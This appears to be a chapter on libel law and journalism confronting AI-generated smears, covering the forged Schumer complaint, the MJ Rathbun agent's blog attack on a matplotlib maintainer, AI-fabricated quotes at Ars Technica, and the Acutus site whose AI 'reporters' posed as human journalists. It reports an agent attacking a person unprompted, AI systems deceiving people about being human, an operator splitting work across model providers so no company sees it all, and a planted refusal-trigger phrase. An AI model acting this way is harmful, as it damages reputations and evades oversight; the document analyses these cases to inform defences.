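
In England a newspaper normally has to prove that a damaging accusation is true. If it can't, section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 offers another defence. The newspaper must show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publication to be in the public interest. This defence can succeed even if the statement was false, and it works the same way whether or not the person suing is a public figure.

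Judges weigh all the circumstances and must allow for editorial judgement. They may consider how serious the allegation was, how reliable the source was, what the newspaper did to verify the story, how urgent it was, and whether the accused had a chance to respond. An editor who printed an anonymous memo without checking its metadata or comparing it with a genuine one would therefore find it hard to show that his belief was reasonable, and this will get harder each year as convincing forgeries become easier to make. If he had seen signs of forgery and ignored them, the defence would almost certainly fail.

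Following up a doubt can help a newsroom defend its story in court. Suppose the reporter recorded the odd date, learned from the technician that she had saved a fresh copy to remove her name, confirmed the missing tests with the caretaker and gave the laboratory a week to answer. The newspaper could then show a judge why it believed the story, even if the missing results later turned up in an outside company's files. If it had never contacted the laboratory, it would probably lose in London, but it might still win in Chicago if the head of the laboratory counted as a public official.

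## Smears by AI agents and the defences outside the newsroom

Libel law gives a newspaper good reason to check an accusation, but someone who wants to ruin a person doesn't need a newspaper. They can give the accusation to people with large followings or post it themselves, and an AI agent can post it too.

### The forged complaint against Chuck Schumer

In December 2017 someone offered news outlets a forged federal lawsuit accusing Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, of sexual harassment. It carried the name of a former staffer. Snopes reported that the file was a password-protected PDF dated 2012, and that the outlets would not run it. Axios, which first reported the forgery, had noticed that the complaint listed no lawyers and described incidents on days when Schumer was travelling. The former staffer told Axios that the claims were false and that someone had forged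 her signature.

The forger did better with two online activists, Chuck Johnson and Mike Cernovich. Johnson announced on Facebook that they were "going to end the career of a U.S. Senator". Cernovich had some credibility because he had recently given BuzzFeed News genuine settlement papers about Congressman John Conyers, who then resigned. Schumer's office gave the forgery to the Capitol Police. Both activists backed down and blamed a hoaxer, and Johnson offered $10,000 for the culprit's name.

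With a language model, the forger could have invented a law firm and moved the incidents to days when Schumer was in Washington. He still couldn't have made the former staffer confirm the story, or put the lawsuit into the court's records without filing it. James Sabatino did file his forged FBI reports in court, and the filing led back to him. So the newsrooms' ordinary checks would probably have stopped a better forgery too. But Schumer also had a spokesman, a diary that other people kept and a police force to call, and few targets have all three.

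### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting software matplotlib, turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a language model its own online accounts and leave it to work. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word post about him on its blog. According to the programmer Willison (2026), it linked to the post from the discussion of the rejected code and accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

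Shambaugh had rejected the code because a machine submitted it, so the accusation had some basis in fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. He had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change. A fact-checker who asked only whether he had rejected the code because an agent submitted it would have found that he had. To learn his reasons, she would have had to ask him, as the no-surprises rule requires.

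At first nobody outside could tell whether the agent had acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that MJ Rathbun might be a human pretending to be an AI. With a reader's help, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack 8 hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whose idea the attack was, because a person could have typed one instruction before or during those hours.

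The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh recounts that the operator described the agent as a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The operator had also switched between several companies' models, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. OpenClaw agents work from a file that describes their personality, and MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but nothing about attacking anyone.

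An anonymous operator has an obvious reason to deny giving the order, and nobody can question him. If the denial is true, no human chose Shambaugh as a target.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog instead of to his reply or the full discussion. This is only his impression of the comments he happened to find, but it suggests that a rebuttal helps little unless readers see it alongside the accusation.

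He was also unusually well prepared, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He knew how such agents worked, so he did not mistake the post for the work of an obsessive who might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from the companies that sell them, and he had several hours free that day to write his own account.

The agent, MJ Rathbun, also published an apology. The website CoClaw quotes the apology ("I crossed a line in my response") and dates it 11 February, apparently within a day of the attack. The agent then kept submitting code to other projects.

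### The quotations Shambaugh never wrote

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It took Shambaugh's side but attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written. In one of them he supposedly warned that false content "can become part of a persistent public record".

Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, said he was in bed with a fever when he tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental AI tool, Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards said that when the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and the exchange left him with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. The tool may have failed because Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it.

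Edwards could have caught the error in seconds by searching the blog for each sentence. He could also have sent the quotations to Shambaugh, who was talking to several other reporters that week but never heard from Ars Technica.

The site withdrew the article the same day, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised two days later. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Shambaugh complained that the vague wording of the withdrawal led some readers to think that the attack itself had never happened. He still considers the episode an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. More than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement, but MJ Rathbun had no editor they could complain to.

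### A wire service with an "AI interviewer"

MJ Rathbun's website described it as an AI. "Michael Chen", who emailed critics of the AI industry in early 2026, introduced himself as a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February email in which he asked the campaign group to respond to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

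Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received a similar request in April. It came from a generic address, gave the full headline of a story Chen had supposedly not yet written, and offered only written questions. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes finding no trace of such a reporter.

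Johnston found the site's editing system because its code was sent to every visitor's browser. The system had a box for questions that "the AI interviewer" should ask and a place for interviews submitted by a "reporter agent". Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months, and Pangram's detector rated 69% of them as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly so. Johnston relies on Pangram's claim that its detector almost never flags human writing as AI-generated, but the code is better evidence. A public database on the site also recorded each article's automated review. A person typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems the review raised. The software marked 42 articles "needs_revision", and Acutus published them anyway.

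At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, answered. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus. Johnston concludes that Fuller was talking to software. The code makes that likely, but the site's records don't prove it for that interview. An agent can get even more cooperation when a known journalist is behind it. Pachal describes one that Amanda Hoover of Business Insider built to conduct live interviews. She told her subjects what it was, and they agreed to be interviewed because they knew her.

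One Acutus article targeted John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety. He had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus listed the clients of his video production firm, which has no connection to the podcast, and wrote that it had emailed each of them to ask whether they knew of the remark and would keep working with him. None agreed to comment publicly, but Acutus said one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. Sherman could lose business because of those emails even if nobody read the article.

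Who paid for the site is much less certain. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus's listed clients include Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the political fund Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of that fund's main donors. Johnston infers that the fund "may be using Acutus to push its political agenda". Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which is fair, since a shared contractor isn't evidence of payment.

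OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Their wider denials have not been entirely consistent. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. But a month before OpenAI published its own denial, the director of one affiliate, Build American AI, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Build American AI also admitted that an outside contractor had run anonymous fake accounts on X, but neither this nor the conflicting statements about funding show who paid for Acutus.

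### Six steps of a smear

To smear someone, a person or an AI agent has to choose a target, collect facts, write the accusation, make evidence for it, post it somewhere and get other people to repeat it.

| Step | What happened in the two cases | Where a newsroom can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | By its operator's account, MJ Rathbun did this unprompted | Nowhere |
| Collect facts | Acutus listed a critic's clients | Nowhere |
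| Write the accusation | AI wrote it in both cases | Nowhere |
| Make evidence | Neither is known to have forged a document | By checking it against records the forger doesn't hold |
| Seed it | MJ Rathbun used its own blog, and Acutus reported emailing the target's clients | Only if it arrives as a tip or an article |
| Get it repeated | Readers repeated MJ Rathbun's version | By asking the accused first, or declining to repeat it |

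People have used AI for the step missing from both cases. The Uber Eats hoaxer had it make a badge and a technical paper, and an agent with the same tools could make them without him. Agents have also emailed story tips to journalists, for example those from iLands. But none of these episodes includes the whole sequence.

Newsrooms can intervene in a smear mainly at the end, and only in the versions that reach them. Like a false freelancer, an agent with a forged memo needs only one acceptance. If it sends 50 outlets a memo accusing the head of the water laboratory of hiding test results, and each independently has a 2% chance of printing it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The real chance should be lower, because most outlets would phone her and the same twelve months of results would satisfy them all. Most of the remaining risk comes from outlets that don't call, and the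 other outlets' checks don't protect her from those.

Their refusals still matter to her, because an accusation that no established newspaper will print has to spread under the name of an obscure blog. But a newspaper that debunks the accusation may spread it further, which the operators behind Operation Overload appear to have wanted.

### Takedowns, bans and fact-checks

Platforms could remove a smear, but few laws require them to. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required them to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover false accusations made in words. MJ Rathbun's account on the code-sharing site GitHub was still active the week after the attack.

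AI companies can ban the people who misuse their models, and they sometimes warn others. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes what happened after OpenAI exposed the promoters of the International Burke Institute. The institute had listed real experts as affiliates, including at least three from the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never heard of it. OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, but the institute's website stayed online and kept publishing. Brandt wants AI companies to report on such operations regularly, because they can see activity that platforms and governments may miss.

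That argument is sound for large operations that use one company's product for months. It applies less well to MJ Rathbun, whose operator had spread the work over several companies. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their websites, but a person running an open model at home doesn't have to use either.

Fact-checkers usually respond even later. Science Feedback's *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person* investigated a website that published false health stories under an invented byline. By then, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had shared one of its articles on X in a post that drew more than 140,000 views. Fact-checkers have to choose among many claims and tend to pick those that have already spread, so most would not notice a smear against the head of a local laboratory until it had made her notorious.

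Search engines and chatbots can spread an accusation that few people have seen. Acutus used files on its site to invite AI programs to read it, so a chatbot might repeat an article that almost no one had opened. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2025 and found that they repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year before. The test is old for this field, and NewsGuard designed some of the questions to draw out false claims. It also used claims already circulating in the news, for which a chatbot could find corrections, whereas a chatbot asked about a private person may find little besides the smear.

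Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, and their safety filters often ended the conversation. He welcomed this as restraint by the AI companies. A reader of his blog suggested that Claude, at least, stopped because people had filled the agent's pages with a test phrase that triggers a refusal. If so, the refusals are poor evidence that chatbots can detect a smear.

### Suing when no author can be found

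A victim can't sue an agent, so she needs to find a person or company to hold responsible. In the United States she can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order the platform to release the account's records. Many state courts follow a version of Dendrite v. Doe, a 2001 New Jersey decision that requires her to try to notify the anonymous author and produce evidence for her claim before she can get the records. The rule also protects the water technician, because the utility could otherwise sue over her anonymous post just to learn her name. If the records lead only to a throwaway email address and a VPN, the victim still has no one to sue.

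A person smeared by an AI agent can rarely win a lawsuit against the website that hosts the accusation, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most liability for what others post. The company that made the model is another possible defendant. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist checked the claim, found it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and partly because the journalist, the only person who read the claim, had checked it and did not believe it.

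An agent's blog post carries no such warning, and many readers may believe it, so the Walters decision does not settle such cases. A victim who finds the operator still has to prove fault. A jury might think it careless to leave an agent with a blog running unsupervised for days, especially after others have done so with bad results. Shambaugh might well have lost even against a named operator, because calling him prejudiced and a gatekeeper is mostly opinion, which American law protects, and the fact behind it was true.

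Governments can find people whom a private victim can't. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, residents received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Two weeks after the primary, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) named the Texas company and the man it had identified as the source. It had worked with a task force of 50 state attorneys general and the Federal Communications Commission. The commission later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. Shambaugh, a software volunteer, had no task force and relied on a reader who was good with spreadsheets.

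### Who gains from calling a story fake

Stronger defences against smears can also increase the liar's dividend, because the public learns to doubt what it reads. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend*. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians through text or video. The researchers showed some participants the politician's claim that the story was misinformation, and showed others an apology or no response.

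Two versions of the false claim raised support for the politician, among members of both parties, more than an apology or silence did. In one he stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in the other he blamed his opponents and rallied his supporters. Both versions worked against written reports but had little effect against video. Participants' general trust in the media did not fall.

Participants read single, hypothetical replies in a survey, with no reporter answering back. The experiments also predate the spread of convincing AI video, so the exception for video may no longer hold. The result for text is more worrying for newsrooms because most leaked documents are text.

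An innocent person's denial sounds like a liar's, so the reporter can learn more from the evidence that comes with it. If the head of the laboratory is innocent, she can offer her test results and name the outside company that holds the originals, while a guilty one would have to forge the results and hope the reporter doesn't call the company.

### Reach and belief

Some researchers think these warnings overstate the danger, because lies were already easy to write. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people already had more falsehoods available than they cared to read. On this view, a smear's effect depends on how many people see it and how many of them believe it, and making smears easier to produce doesn't change either very much.

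Acutus fits the argument well. Plagiarism Today calls it a dismal failure that attracted almost no traffic, and it had published nothing new since its exposure. The same article cites NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites, which rose from 277 in June 2023 to more than 3,700, but a site on that list may have no readers. Brandt likewise describes the Burke Institute's reach as modest. OpenAI placed the institute at the bottom of the third level on a six-level scale that researchers use for influence operations.

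The most careful measurement of an online influence campaign's effects uses data that predates language models. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on what the Twitter accounts they followed had posted during the 2016 election. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and most of those users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

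AI-written propaganda can persuade the people who read it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested articles on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who had read no article agreed with a typical article's claim, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. So Acutus was probably limited by its small audience. One way to get a larger audience is to buy an established news site. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) describe owners who bought several and filled them with AI-written articles under invented names. The owners claim 50 million page views a month.

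The sceptics are largely right about elections, where changing the result means persuading many voters. A smear against one person may need to persuade only a handful of readers. Sherman's clients were few enough to list in an article. The smear against the head of the laboratory might succeed if only the utility's board and a few parents at the school believed the memo. National opinion surveys would not detect that, and nobody seems to have measured how often a private person loses a job or a contract because of a smear.

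Agents might also make it easier to convince readers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns of large groups of agents that keep lasting identities, join real communities, adjust to how people respond and vary their wording to hide their coordination. To a reader, they would look like many independent people who agree. The article is a forecast based on what the components can already do, and does not report on such a swarm in action. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) discussed swarms together with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted a lot of attention that winter, but 404 Media found that much of the activity on Moltbook came from people posing as agents.

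The warning affects how a reporter should count sources. Pachal mentions that *Wired* traced three of the AI agents it profiled, all looking for work as journalists, to one human creator. If three strangers write to a reporter about the head of the laboratory, each with a different story and writing style, she should count them as one source until she has met at least two of them.
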